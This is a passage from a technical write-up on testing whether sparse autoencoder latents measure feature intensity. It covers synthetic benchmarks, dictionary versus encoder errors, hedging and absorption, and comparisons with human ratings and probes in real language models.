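3. Hold these values fixed and update the decoder directions and bias to reduce the squared error. An extra penalty pushes apart directions that are very similar and active in the same sample.

ConSDL recovered the planted directions and values almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, which combined four dictionary sizes with four distributions of feature frequency. Its success with 12,288 features shows that the directions and values could be recovered from the data at that size, so the SAEs failed there because of their training.

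Refitting affected the dictionary as well as the values. The researchers trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents on the language model Pythia-160M, tuning the penalty to keep L0 similar across them. With sparse coding alone, 9,767 latents never fired and the reconstruction explained 69% of the variance. With refitting added, every latent fired and the reconstruction explained 92%, but there were 3,191 near-duplicates. Adding the penalty on similar directions as well eliminated the duplicates.

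ConSDL needs more computation than a ReLU SAE. With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M and one H100 graphics processor, a ReLU SAE takes 0.14 microseconds per token to compute its values and 0.97 to train, while ConSDL takes 8.22 and 10.45. Training on 500 million tokens would therefore take about 87 minutes instead of 8, not counting the language model's own computation. This is practical for a small model, but Choi and colleagues haven't tested ConSDL on models with billions of parameters. For a test of latent values, the extra time for re-optimisation hardly matters, because a million samples would take about 8 seconds at the same speed.

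### When the dictionary is the bottleneck

In March 2026, Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the dictionary was the main problem and that replacing the encoder didn't help much. Their experiment comes closest to the full sequence. They ran FISTA on the SAE's dictionary, starting once from zero and once from the encoder's output, and compared the resulting values with the SAE's own. They also ran FISTA on the planted dictionary and on a dictionary learned by DL-FISTA, an older method related to ConSDL that alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates.

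The SAE's values and both re-optimised versions had coefficient correlations of about 0.15 to 0.4. DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 at smaller sizes, and FISTA on the planted dictionary stayed at 0.95 or above on samples like those in training. Starting from zero or from the encoder's output made no difference after 100 iterations, as expected for a problem with a single optimum. A tester who gets two different answers therefore knows that the optimiser hasn't finished.

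The penalty for re-optimisation was 1,000 times the one used in SAE training, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried a wide range of penalties. With 5,000 features, the best penalty raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below the 0.95 reached with the planted dictionary. The decoder directions at this size had cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the planted ones. A TopK SAE activated the right number of latents, but only 3% of them were correct, and refitting made its values worse.

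This agrees with the 12,288-feature rows in the table above. The two papers differ mainly in how well their SAEs learned the directions, and their different settings may explain why. The last row of the next table uses a rule from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who found that when k of N features are active, FISTA on the planted dictionary becomes nearly perfect at about 2k·ln(N/k) dimensions.

| | Barin-Pacela, smaller test | Barin-Pacela, largest test | Choi, smallest test | Choi, largest test |
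|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 100 | 10,000 | 3,072 | 12,288 |
| Active per sample | 10 | 10 | about 60 | about 60 |
| Training samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average occurrences of each feature | 500 | 5 | about 19,500 | about 4,900 |
| Dimensions needed by the rule | 46 | 138 | 472 | 639 |

Choi and colleagues used 768 dimensions, so by this rule even their hardest setting was solvable with the right dictionary. The more striking difference is the amount of data, since with 10,000 features, each appeared in only about five training samples. DL-FISTA's results suggest that this is far too few. With 100 features, its correlation was about 0.5 when each feature appeared 10 times and about 0.98 when each appeared 100 times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only at 100 features, so their results at larger sizes may reflect scarce data more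 than dictionary learning in general.

Too little sparsity is a more likely cause of the failures with 100 features than scarce data. The SAEs there hardly improved with up to 100,000 samples, and the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs kept about 90% of their latents active, although only 10 of the 100 features were present in each sample. By contrast, the ReLU SAE that Choi and colleagues trained on 3,072 features had an L0 of 67, close to the true 60. When nearly all of an SAE's latents are active, training puts little pressure on it to give each feature its own direction, so a stronger sparsity penalty might have produced better dictionaries.

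The TopK SAE, whose sparsity was correct by design, was the exception. With 100 features, its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the planted ones, but only about half of its active latents were correct. FISTA on this dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87, even for combinations of features absent from training. In a separate experiment of the same size, the TopK SAE's own values levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45. The two figures come from different test sets, but they suggest that the encoder was the larger problem for this SAE, as it was for the SAEs with good dictionaries in October.

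A tester should check the decoder cosine score before attributing error to the encoder. If the score is near 1, re-optimising the latent values can measure how much accuracy the encoder loses. If it is around 0.2, the re-optimised values describe the wrong directions, so an encoder whose values are close to them isn't necessarily accurate.

### Better reconstruction from interference

Iterative methods can also make values less accurate. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that this inflates the first value when directions overlap. Suppose two features have intensities 3 and 2 along unit directions d₁ and d₂, whose inner product is 0.2. The first latent gets 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4. The remainder is 2d₂ − 0.4d₁, so the second latent gets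 2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.92. FISTA adjusts both values together and would return 3 and 2, apart from shrinkage.

These two steps leave a remainder of −0.4d₁ + 0.08d₂. If the SAE has to pick a third latent, it can reduce the error by choosing one that points roughly away from d₁, even though that latent's feature is absent. The larger the dictionary relative to the number of dimensions, the easier it is to find such a latent.

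Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a pattern that fits this mechanism when they varied the number of dimensions in SynthSAEBench from 1,536 down to 256, with every SAE at an L0 of 25. As the directions became more crowded, the other architectures explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, but their decoder cosine and F1 scores fell. They were using the overlaps between directions to reconstruct activations without learning the planted features. The experiment didn't compare latent values with intensities, but a latent that fires to cancel a leftover error can't be measuring its feature's intensity.

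The same risk applies to re-optimisation when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, as in the standard SynthSAEBench setup. The optimiser uses the existing latents to help reconstruct features that have no latent, just as refitting raised a correct value of 3 to 3.6 in the earlier example. The difference a_L − a_P would include the extra 0.6 as dictionary error, but it wouldn't show whether the direction was wrong or another direction was missing.

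To separate these two causes, the tester makes one more substitution and runs the optimiser on only the planted directions of the matched features. If the resulting values are close to a_L but far from a_P, the error comes from features that the SAE doesn't represent. If the values are much closer to c than a_L is, the error comes from the learned directions.

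## How other features distort a latent's value

When a learned direction is slightly wrong, the error in the latent's value depends on which other features are in the sample. The same feature intensity then produces different latent values in different samples, and recalibrating that latent alone cannot correct this.

### A slightly tilted latent

Suppose a latent's encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with feature 1. The rest of each lies along feature 2, which is at right angles to feature 1. That remainder has length √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31, so without biases the latent's value is

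a = 0.95c₁ + 0.31c₂

Feature 1 alone at intensity 1 reads 0.95. If feature 2 is also present at intensity 1, the latent reads 1.26.

| Intensity of feature 1 | Feature 2 absent | Feature 2 at 0.5 | Feature 2 at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.26 |

Each column gives a straight line with slope 0.95, and feature 2 only moves the line up. The plot therefore shows parallel bands if feature 2 has a few fixed levels, and a smear if it varies continuously. A latent value of 0.79 can come from an intensity of 0.5 with feature 2 present or 0.83 without it.

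Even at a cosine of 0.95, a latent's value can be an inaccurate measure of a feature's intensity. If feature 1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and feature 2 is independently present at intensity 1 in half of the samples, the correlation between the latent's value and feature 1 is only 0.87. A match at the 0.8 threshold could be much worse, because the remainder then has length 0.6. When feature 1 has intensity 1, the latent's value is 0.8 without feature 2 and 1.4 with it.

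Refitting helps only if another active latent can account for feature 2. If the tilted latent is the only active one, its value already gives the best reconstruction, so refitting doesn't change it. If an accurate latent for feature 2 is also active, refitting lowers the tilted latent's value from 1.26 to 1/0.95 = 1.05, which is much closer to its value of 0.95 when only feature 1 is present.

### Too few active latents

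Training can produce this kind of tilt when the SAE's L0 is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 50 features at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions. The features had random correlations, and an average of 11 were active per sample. The paper then trained BatchTopK SAEs at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18.

At 11, the decoder directions matched the planted ones. At 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the worst. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

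A smaller experiment shows that correlations between features determine the mixture. The data had five features with a true L0 of 2, and feature 0 was correlated with each of the other four. The SAE started from the correct dictionary, but with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features all picked up a component of feature 0. This component had the same sign as the correlation, and when the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

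This mixing can lower the reconstruction loss. Suppose two features are at right angles and the SAE can use only one latent per sample. In 40% of samples feature 1 is alone at intensity 1, and in another 40% both features are present at intensity 1. A latent pointing along feature 1 reconstructs the first group exactly but misses feature 2 in the second, so its average squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A latent halfway between the features reconstructs the second group exactly and has a squared error of 0.5 on the first, so its average is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

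In the 50-feature data, the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. A tester who chose between them by reconstruction error would pick the SAE over the correct dictionary.

These experiments measured directions and reconstruction errors, but their results imply shifts in latent values like those in the table above. The presence of one feature raises the latent value for another if the two often occur together, and lowers it if they rarely do. For example, with a negative tilt of the same size, the latent value for intensity 1 is 0.95 when feature 1 is alone and 0.64 when both features are present. Many features also get no latent value of their own, since five active latents can't track 11 features separately.

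A positive tilt is easy to miss in ordinary samples. If feature 2 is present at intensity 1 in 90% of feature 1's occurrences, most points lie on the upper band, and the plot looks like one line with an offset of about 0.3. The tester needs samples of feature 1 without feature 2 to see the lower band.

On planted data, the tester knows the true L0 and can set it from the start. Correcting it later may not be enough. SAEs whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong directions at the end, whereas SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right ones.

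### Too few latents in the dictionary

Training also pushes an SAE to mix features when it has fewer latents than there are features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and shows it in the smallest possible SAE, with one latent. The data contain two features at right angles, both with intensity 1 when present.

When the features were independent, the latent learned feature 1 exactly. The decoder bias included feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, which was the probability that feature 2 was present. The researchers then made feature 2 a child of feature 1, so that it appeared only when feature 1 did. Feature 1 was present in 25% of samples, and feature 2 was present in a fifth of those. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent's cosine similarity with feature 2 was then about a quarter of its similarity with feature 1.

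A short calculation gives almost the same ratio. For one latent with no biases and the same unit direction in encoder and decoder, the squared error is the squared length of the activation minus the squared reading. Let the direction have components u along the parent and v along the child. Training then maximises

0.20u² + 0.05(u + v)²

The best direction has v/u = 0.24, which gives u = 0.97 and v = 0.23. Its average squared error is 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a direction exactly along the parent.

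If the latent's value is the projection of the activation onto this direction, the value is 0.97 when the parent is present alone at intensity 1, and 1.20 when the child is also present. The child thus raises the value by about a quarter, although the parent's intensity hasn't changed. These values are predictions, since the experiment fixed all intensities at 1 and measured only directions.

A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing when the features were only weakly correlated and each could also occur alone, because a positive component of feature 2 then made the latent fire more often. It made no difference for the parent and child, since the child never occurs without the parent. It didn't help with negatively correlated features either, because a negative component never makes the latent fire more often. Adding a second latent solved both correlated cases the researchers tried, one positive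 and one negative.

When there are more features than latents, setting the right L0 doesn't fully separate the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on their 50 features. The latents' directions were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common, but they still contained components of the other 25. The standard SynthSAEBench setup should have the same problem, and its best L0 is probably below the average number of active features in the data.

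SAEs trained on real models probably hedge too. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose components along the new latents' directions. In every SAE they tested on Gemma-2-2B, up to 65,536 latents, the old decoder directions moved more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. This movement was much larger in narrow SAEs than in wide ones.

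### When a specific latent silences a general one

A wider dictionary causes a different problem when features form a hierarchy. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an L1 SAE with four latents on data built from four features at right angles, all with intensity 1. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, much as the word "short" always has the property "starts with S".

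The parent's latent kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing when the child was present. The child's latent pointed between the two features' directions and reconstructed both features. The researchers call this absorption.

The sparsity penalty favors a single combined latent when parent and child occur together. If both have intensity 1, two separate latents have a total value of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them, with a decoder direction of length 1, reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2 ≈ 1.41, so the penalty is lower.

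The clearest evidence about values comes from a version in which the parent's intensity varied. These are the published examples:

| Parent intensity | Child intensity | Value of the parent's latent | Value of the child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The paper calls this partial absorption. When the child is present, both non-zero values of the parent's latent are 0.78 below the parent's intensity. The child's latent seems to supply a fixed amount of the parent, 0.78, and the parent's own latent adds the rest. The parent's response curve therefore has two branches. One follows the identity line, and the other runs 0.78 below it and reaches zero at an intensity of 0.78.

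Absorption can occur even if the hierarchy is imperfect. In a test where the parent feature was absent from 5% of the child feature's occurrences, the parent's latent still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when the child was present.

The "short" example comes from an SAE on Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with a probe for "starts with S" is about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe direction. Removing the "short" latent's whole contribution strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Removing only the part outside the probe direction had no significant effect.

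Their measure of how often absorption happens counts only cases where the main latents are inactive, so it misses partial absorption. A test of latent values should record both full and partial absorption.

Hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative one. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their first latents act as a narrow SAE. In one toy model with three equally common children, Chanin and colleagues made the two effects nearly cancel by weighting the first latent's reconstruction loss by 0.25. When the children were not equally common, no single weight worked for all of them.

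### A merged latent under TopK

TopK's limit on active latents can also lead to merging. Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 1 has one latent along the parent direction and another halfway between the parent and child directions, and each latent uses the same unit vector in its encoder and decoder. If the parent has intensity p and the child has intensity q, the first latent's value before TopK is p and the merged latent's is (p + q)/√2. TopK keeps the larger value and sets the other to zero.

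| Parent p | Child q | Reading of parent's latent | Reading of merged latent | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | Parent's latent at 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.06 | Merged latent at 1.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | Merged latent at 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.77 | Parent's latent at 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | Merged latent at 2.12 |

The plot of the parent latent's value against the parent's intensity splits into two branches, one where the value equals the intensity and one where it is zero. For example, when the parent's intensity is 1, its latent has value 1 if the parent appears alone, but 0 if the child is also present at intensity 0.5. In the second case the merged latent has value 1.06, which matches neither feature's intensity. The parent's latent drops to zero whenever the child's intensity is more than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times the parent's. Below that ratio, the parent's latent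 has the correct value, but no latent records the child's intensity.

The tester may never plot the merged latent. Its direction lies halfway between the parent's and the child's, which is too far from the child's to meet the 0.8 threshold for a match, so the child stays unmatched. Matching by activity would find the merged latent, since it fires only when the child is present.

Plotting a merged latent's value against the child's intensity can hide the parent's contribution if the generator scales the child's intensity with the parent's. Suppose the child's intensity is always half the parent's intensity, p. The latent's value is then 1.5p/√2 = 1.06p, which is 2.12 times the child's intensity. The plot is a straight line through zero, so the tester would conclude that dividing by 2.12 recovers the child's intensity. But when both features have intensity 1, the latent's value is 1.41, and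 dividing by 2.12 gives 0.67 instead of 1.

Scaling also makes complete absorption easier to learn. According to Chanin and colleagues, absorption is partial because one latent can't change the ratio between the parent's and child's intensities, so the parent's latent has to make corrections. If the ratio is fixed, no corrections are needed. In SynthSAEBench the ratio varies, but often only a little. A latent that fits a child at 0.8 times its parent's intensity still captures 99.7% of the squared length when the ratio is 0.9.

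The parent's own curve still has a branch at zero, so the tester should plot it too. A better safeguard is to vary the parent and child independently in the test samples, using several levels of each, so that the merged latent's values no longer lie on one line.

### One strong feature spread over several latents

TopK SAEs can also split a single component among several latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models where a few very large coordinates put most of the variance along one direction, including 70 to 99.9% of it in the middle layers.

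Their explanation starts with a component of intensity c along a unit direction v. One latent along v can reconstruct it with a value of c. So can two latents at an angle θ on either side of v, each with the value

c/(2 cos θ)

Two latents can represent one feature together if their decoder directions tilt away from the feature's direction v by the same angle θ on opposite sides. When both are equally active, the components perpendicular to v cancel. At θ = 30°, each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with v and a value of 0.58c, where c is the feature's true intensity. The reconstruction is exact, so refitting the values to reduce reconstruction error doesn't change them. A tester would see that each latent's value tracks the intensity well, with a slope of 0.58, and might blame shrinkage, although TopK has no sparsity penalty to cause it.

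An L1 penalty favors the single latent over the pair, because the pair's values sum to c/cos θ = 1.15c, while the single latent's value is c. Under TopK, the larger total adds no penalty as long as enough latents can be active.

Delisle and Tan had no known intensities to compare with, so they tested whether SAEs trained from different random seeds learned the same latents. They ranked latents by how much zeroing each one raised the language model's prediction loss. In GPT-2, only 6.4% of the top 50 latents had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that of a latent in another run. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised this to 94.9%, while L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5 and the reconstruction error hardly changed.

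However, the L1 penalty doesn't seem to have gathered the component into one latent. The number of partly aligned latents (those with a squared cosine between 0.01 and 0.3) rose from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE. The two-latent example explains why TopK solutions are arbitrary, but it doesn't predict this increase. An L1 penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a correct value for the dominant component, and it also shrinks latent values.

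For planted data, the main risk is a feature far stronger than all the others. The tester can remove this dominant component before training. Delisle and Tan did this in the affected models, and the share of top latents with a counterpart in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. To check for splitting, the tester can multiply each active latent's value by its decoder direction's cosine with v and add the results. In the example, this gives 2 × 0.58c × 0.87 = c, so the SAE has represented the full intensity but split it across two latents.

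### Reading the cause from the plot

When a latent mixes two features, its plot shows parallel bands if the second feature's intensity is independent of the first's, which is on the horizontal axis. If the second feature's intensity scales with the first's, the plot shows a fan. For example, the tilted latent introduced at the start has a slope of 0.95 when feature 2 is absent, 1.11 when it is half as strong as feature 1, and 1.26 when the two are equally strong. All three lines start at zero. An SAE that scales each activation to length 1 can also produce a fan.

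The weights help distinguish hedging from absorption. Hedging affects the encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption makes the parent's encoder respond negatively to the child and leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged. If the planted directions overlap, the tester should first subtract that overlap from the decoder cosines. Retraining with more latents is slower but also helps distinguish the two, because it usually reduces hedging and increases absorption.

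| Shape of the plot | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel bands | The latent mixes in another feature, because L0 is too low or the dictionary too narrow | Colour the points by the presence of each correlated feature. The bands should separate, and the encoder and decoder should both lean towards that feature. |
| Identity branch and zero branch | Another latent has absorbed the feature | Add only the child to isolated samples of the parent. The parent's latent should switch off, and the latent that replaces it should point partly along the parent. If the parent's latent stays on, look for a TopK cut-off that other features raise. |
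| Identity branch and a lower parallel branch that ends at zero | Partial absorption | Repeat the previous test at several parent intensities. The gap between the branches should stay constant until the lower one reaches zero. |
| Fan of lines from zero | A mixed-in feature scales with this one, or the SAE scales its inputs | Hold the other feature at a fixed intensity. Mixing should now give parallel bands. If the SAE scales its inputs, multiplying each value by the activation's original length should close the fan. |
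| One straight line with a slope below 1, without any penalty | Several latents share the feature | Add up the active latents' contributions along the planted direction. The total should equal the intensity. |

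## Comparing latent values with graded attributes and probe outputs in real models

In a real model, nobody knows how much of a feature an activation contains, so the tester needs another number to compare with the latent's value. None of the five main candidates is quite the same as the planted intensity.

| Reference | What it measures | How it can differ from what the model represents |
|---|---|---|
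| Human ratings, such as how positive a sentence is | How strongly readers perceive the attribute | Readers disagree, and the model may use another scale |
| A quantity in the text, such as a number or a date | The quantity itself, exactly | The model may represent what the quantity implies, or only part of it |
| A computed likelihood ratio | How strongly the text indicates the attribute | It depends on the tester's own statistics, and strong evidence isn't high intensity |
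| A probe's output | What a linear model can predict from the activation | The probe can use other attributes that correlate with this one |
| A known dose of a direction added to the activation | The length of the added vector | The direction may be wrong, and the activation may already contain some of the feature |

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early paper on SAEs by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, used a likelihood ratio to study a latent for Arabic script in a small language model. It compared the latent's values with the log of the ratio between a string's probability in Arabic text and its probability in text of all kinds.

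This reference has a maximum value. If 1% of all text is Arabic, every string that occurs only in Arabic is 100 times as probable there as in text overall, so its log ratio is ln 100 = 4.6. If the latent's values differ among those strings, the plot shows a vertical spread of points at 4.6, which may or may not be an error.

### Building the graded items

The test items should differ in the attribute and in as little else as possible. For sentiment, the tester could write sentences such as "The soup at the station café was dreadful" and replace the last word with "poor", "ordinary", "good" or "superb". Using the same words for soups, films and hotels prevents the topic from predicting the rating. Each level needs several words, because otherwise a latent that responds only to "superb" would look like a sentiment latent.

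Adding an intensifier such as "very" is riskier than replacing a word, because the added word could make a latent fall to zero even though the attribute became stronger. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak put up to five adjectives in front of a noun and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself. Some of the latents active for "shovel" switched off when adjectives such as "yellow" came before it, even though the phrase still described a shovel.

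When the graded attribute is a number in the prompt, the tester can change it and keep the rest of the text identical. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for many emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test that Anthropic describes, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice, and only the dose changes between prompts. The researchers measured activation along the emotion directions immediately before the model's reply. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, used Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the effect of changing the number. Neither study used SAE latents, but the same prompts would work for testing them.

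A prompt can state an exact dose, but danger isn't proportional to dose. If the two smallest doses are both harmless, a latent for danger should have the same value for both. A tester who expected the value to rise in proportion to the dose would wrongly report a fault. Larger numbers also tend to have more digits, so it is safer to use only numbers with the same number of digits. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also tests whether a neuron responds the same way to "17" and "seventeen", which helps separate the quantity from its spelling.

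With the items ready, the test has five steps:

1. Decide where to read the latent, for example at the last token of each sentence, before looking at any values. Taking the highest value in the sentence would favour longer sentences.
2. Divide the items into two sets, with no topic or rated word in both. A random split would put near-copies of the same sentence on both sides.
3. Choose the latent on the first set.
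4. On the second set, plot the latent's mean value at each level, its spread, and the share of items where it is zero. Add the rank correlation and the isotonic fit used for planted data.
5. Shuffle the ratings among the items and repeat everything, including the choice of latent, to find out what scores chance can produce.

A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular length in activation space, so the slope has no correct value and the error against the identity line is meaningless. Only the shape of the curve and the scatter around it are evidence for or against the latent.

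### What chance and noisy ratings do to the correlation

Testers need separate items for choosing a latent and for testing it, because an SAE has so many latents that some can correlate with the attribute by chance. Suppose a tester has 50 items and none of an SAE's 16,384 latents has anything to do with the attribute. If the values are independent and roughly normal, each latent has a probability of about 0.00011 of correlating with the attribute above 0.5. The expected number of such latents is 16,384 × 0.00011 = 1.8, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^−1.8 = 0.83. The highest correlation among the latents is typically about 0.52.

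Searching 12 SAEs from different layers raises the expected number of latents with a chance correlation above 0.5 from 1.8 to about 21. With 200 items and one SAE, the highest chance correlation typically falls to about 0.27. A latent that exceeded 0.5 by chance has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of doing so again on a fresh set of 50 items. Real latent values are mostly zero and far from normally distributed, so shuffling the ratings gives a better estimate for a particular SAE than this calculation does.

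Noise in the ratings has the opposite effect and makes real agreement look weaker. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in the average ratings comes from real differences between items, and the rest from disagreement among raters. Even a latent that followed the real differences perfectly would correlate with the ratings at only √0.8 = 0.89. An observed correlation of 0.80 corresponds to 0.80/√0.8 = 0.89 with noise-free ratings. Doubling the number of raters raises the reliability to 2 × 0.8/1.8 = 0.89 and the maximum correlation to 0.94.

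Rating noise also flattens the response curve. An item rated two standard deviations above the mean was probably rated that high partly because of noise, and its expected true position is only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above. The latent's mean value is therefore too low at that rating and too high at the bottom of the scale. This problem didn't arise with planted data, because the intensities were exact.

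### What studies with human ratings have found

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare a graded attribute with the value of a single latent. Most use many latents at once, sets of active latents, or directions that don't come from an SAE.

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison with the most ratings. It uses ratings of valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how agitating it is) for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. The researchers ran each word through Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT and encoded the activations with six SAEs per model. They then trained LightGBM, a regression method, to predict the ratings from the latent values and tested it on held-out words.

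The predictions correlated with the ratings far more strongly than in tests with shuffled ratings, where 95% of correlations were below 0.01. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. Latents linked to emotion words in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as all the latents together, and better than latents linked to emotion words in neither language.

These results show that the latents jointly contain information about valence, but they provide little evidence about the response curve of any single latent. The English emotion set from one Gemma SAE had 8,249 latents, about half of the dictionary. LightGBM also builds decision trees, which only check whether a value is above or below a cut-off. Replacing every latent value with its square root would preserve the order of the values, so the predictions would be essentially unchanged. Rerunning the regression with each latent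 reduced to on or off would show how much the sizes of the values contribute.

Bolik and colleagues compared latents with human ratings of typicality, in which a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. They measured how much the set of active latents for "bird" overlapped with the set for each species. In their main test, on Gemma 3 270M, the rank correlations with human ratings were close to zero for most categories. The overlap measure ignores the latent values, so the values could still follow typicality. The model's original activations didn't reproduce the human rankings well either, which suggests that typicality information was already weak before the SAE processed the activations.

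Other studies compare human ratings with directions in the original activations. This approach goes back at least to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues described a sentiment direction. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) defines such a direction on one rated collection of texts and tests it on another, which is a good design for latents too. The second collection matters because the direction can depend on the texts. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), the direction of the valence axis depended on which stories the researchers used, although the main emotion axis correlated with human valence ratings to a similar degree whichever model had written the test stories. That correlation reached 0.72 in one layer of Apertus 8B.

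Latent values can't be negative, unlike readings along a direction, which limits a latent's correlation with sentiment ratings even if it measures the positive half of the scale perfectly. The tester should look for a second latent that covers the negative half. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a layout in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B that would need two latents, with neutral emotions at the point of a V and positive and negative emotions along its two arms.

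Training an SAE on the ratings makes its agreement with them much less informative. *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) trains an SAE both to reconstruct activations and to predict people's scores on PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. If a latent in such an SAE follows the scores, that is partly because the SAE was trained to predict them.

### A test that ignores magnitudes on purpose

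In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on image representations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched the latents to human annotations. They compared matching methods that use latent values with methods that ignore them. The annotations are all yes or no, and cover 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast, in one dataset and 80 kinds of objects in the other.

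Their own method treats each latent as either on or off. It first picks the latent that best predicts an attribute, then adds others to cover the images missed so far, up to three latents in total. It counts the attribute as present if any of the chosen latents fires. The alternative, non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, picks latents using their raw values.

Each method's score was the F1 of its matches minus the F1 for an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary produces better matches by chance. On the object images, the magnitude-aware method was competitive in small and medium dictionaries but fell behind in the largest. On the bird images, its score was close to zero, and with only one latent per attribute it did worse than an untrained SAE.

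A second test used pairs of images that differed in one attribute. For example, an image editor changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. The score measures whether the matched latents switch on when their attribute appears and off when it disappears. The binary method scored higher at almost every dictionary size, on both datasets and with all four types of SAE.

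Klotz and colleagues give two reasons for binary scoring. First, the annotations are binary and the SAE's sparsity already selects which concepts are present, so they expect on/off patterns to separate attributes better than raw values. Second, they want to penalise a latent whose low values indicate one concept and whose high values indicate another. They consider such a latent badly disentangled, but a magnitude-aware method might reward it for matching one of the concepts.

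Their second argument is reasonable for a test of whether each latent stands for one concept. It doesn't settle whether latent values measure intensity, because neither test could give a latent a higher score for doing so. With yes-or-no labels, a bird with faint stripes and a bird with bold ones both count as 1. The test with edited images also reduces the latents to on or off, so a latent that falls from 3 to 0.5 counts as unchanged. This probably favours the binary method, which chose its latents by the same criterion.

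The image pairs would be more useful for testing intensity if the editor changed an attribute in several steps, such as from faint to bold stripes, and the tester recorded the raw latent values. With the binary method, latents matched to attributes that the editor was supposed to leave alone switched on or off in 12% of cases for objects and 21% for birds. A graded version would also need to check for these side effects.

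### Attributes spread over several latents

The tests so far look for a latent whose value rises with the attribute, but there may be no such latent for numbers, dates and temperatures. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such attributes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for different years, days or temperatures lie along curves, not straight lines. Moving the activation along a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly.

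They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Each latent covered a limited stretch of a curve, and neighbouring latents overlapped. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit, and so fired on every tenth year, and others that responded to the decade.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates the division with a circle that an SAE covers with 4, 8 or 24 latents. Using more latents lowers the reconstruction error that training penalizes. Suppose the circle has radius 1, the latents are evenly spaced, and only the closest one fires. With 8 latents, a point is at most 22.5 degrees from the nearest decoder direction, so the largest squared error is sin²(22.5°) = 0.15. With 24 latents, the largest squared error is sin²(7.5°) =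 0.02.

In the 8-latent case, a latent's value is 1 at the centre of its section and cos(22.5°) = 0.92 at the edges, so it hardly changes as the position moves through 45 degrees. Nearly all the information about the attribute is in which latent fires, so it would be a mistake to read the value as an amount, even though the SAE reconstructs the curve well.

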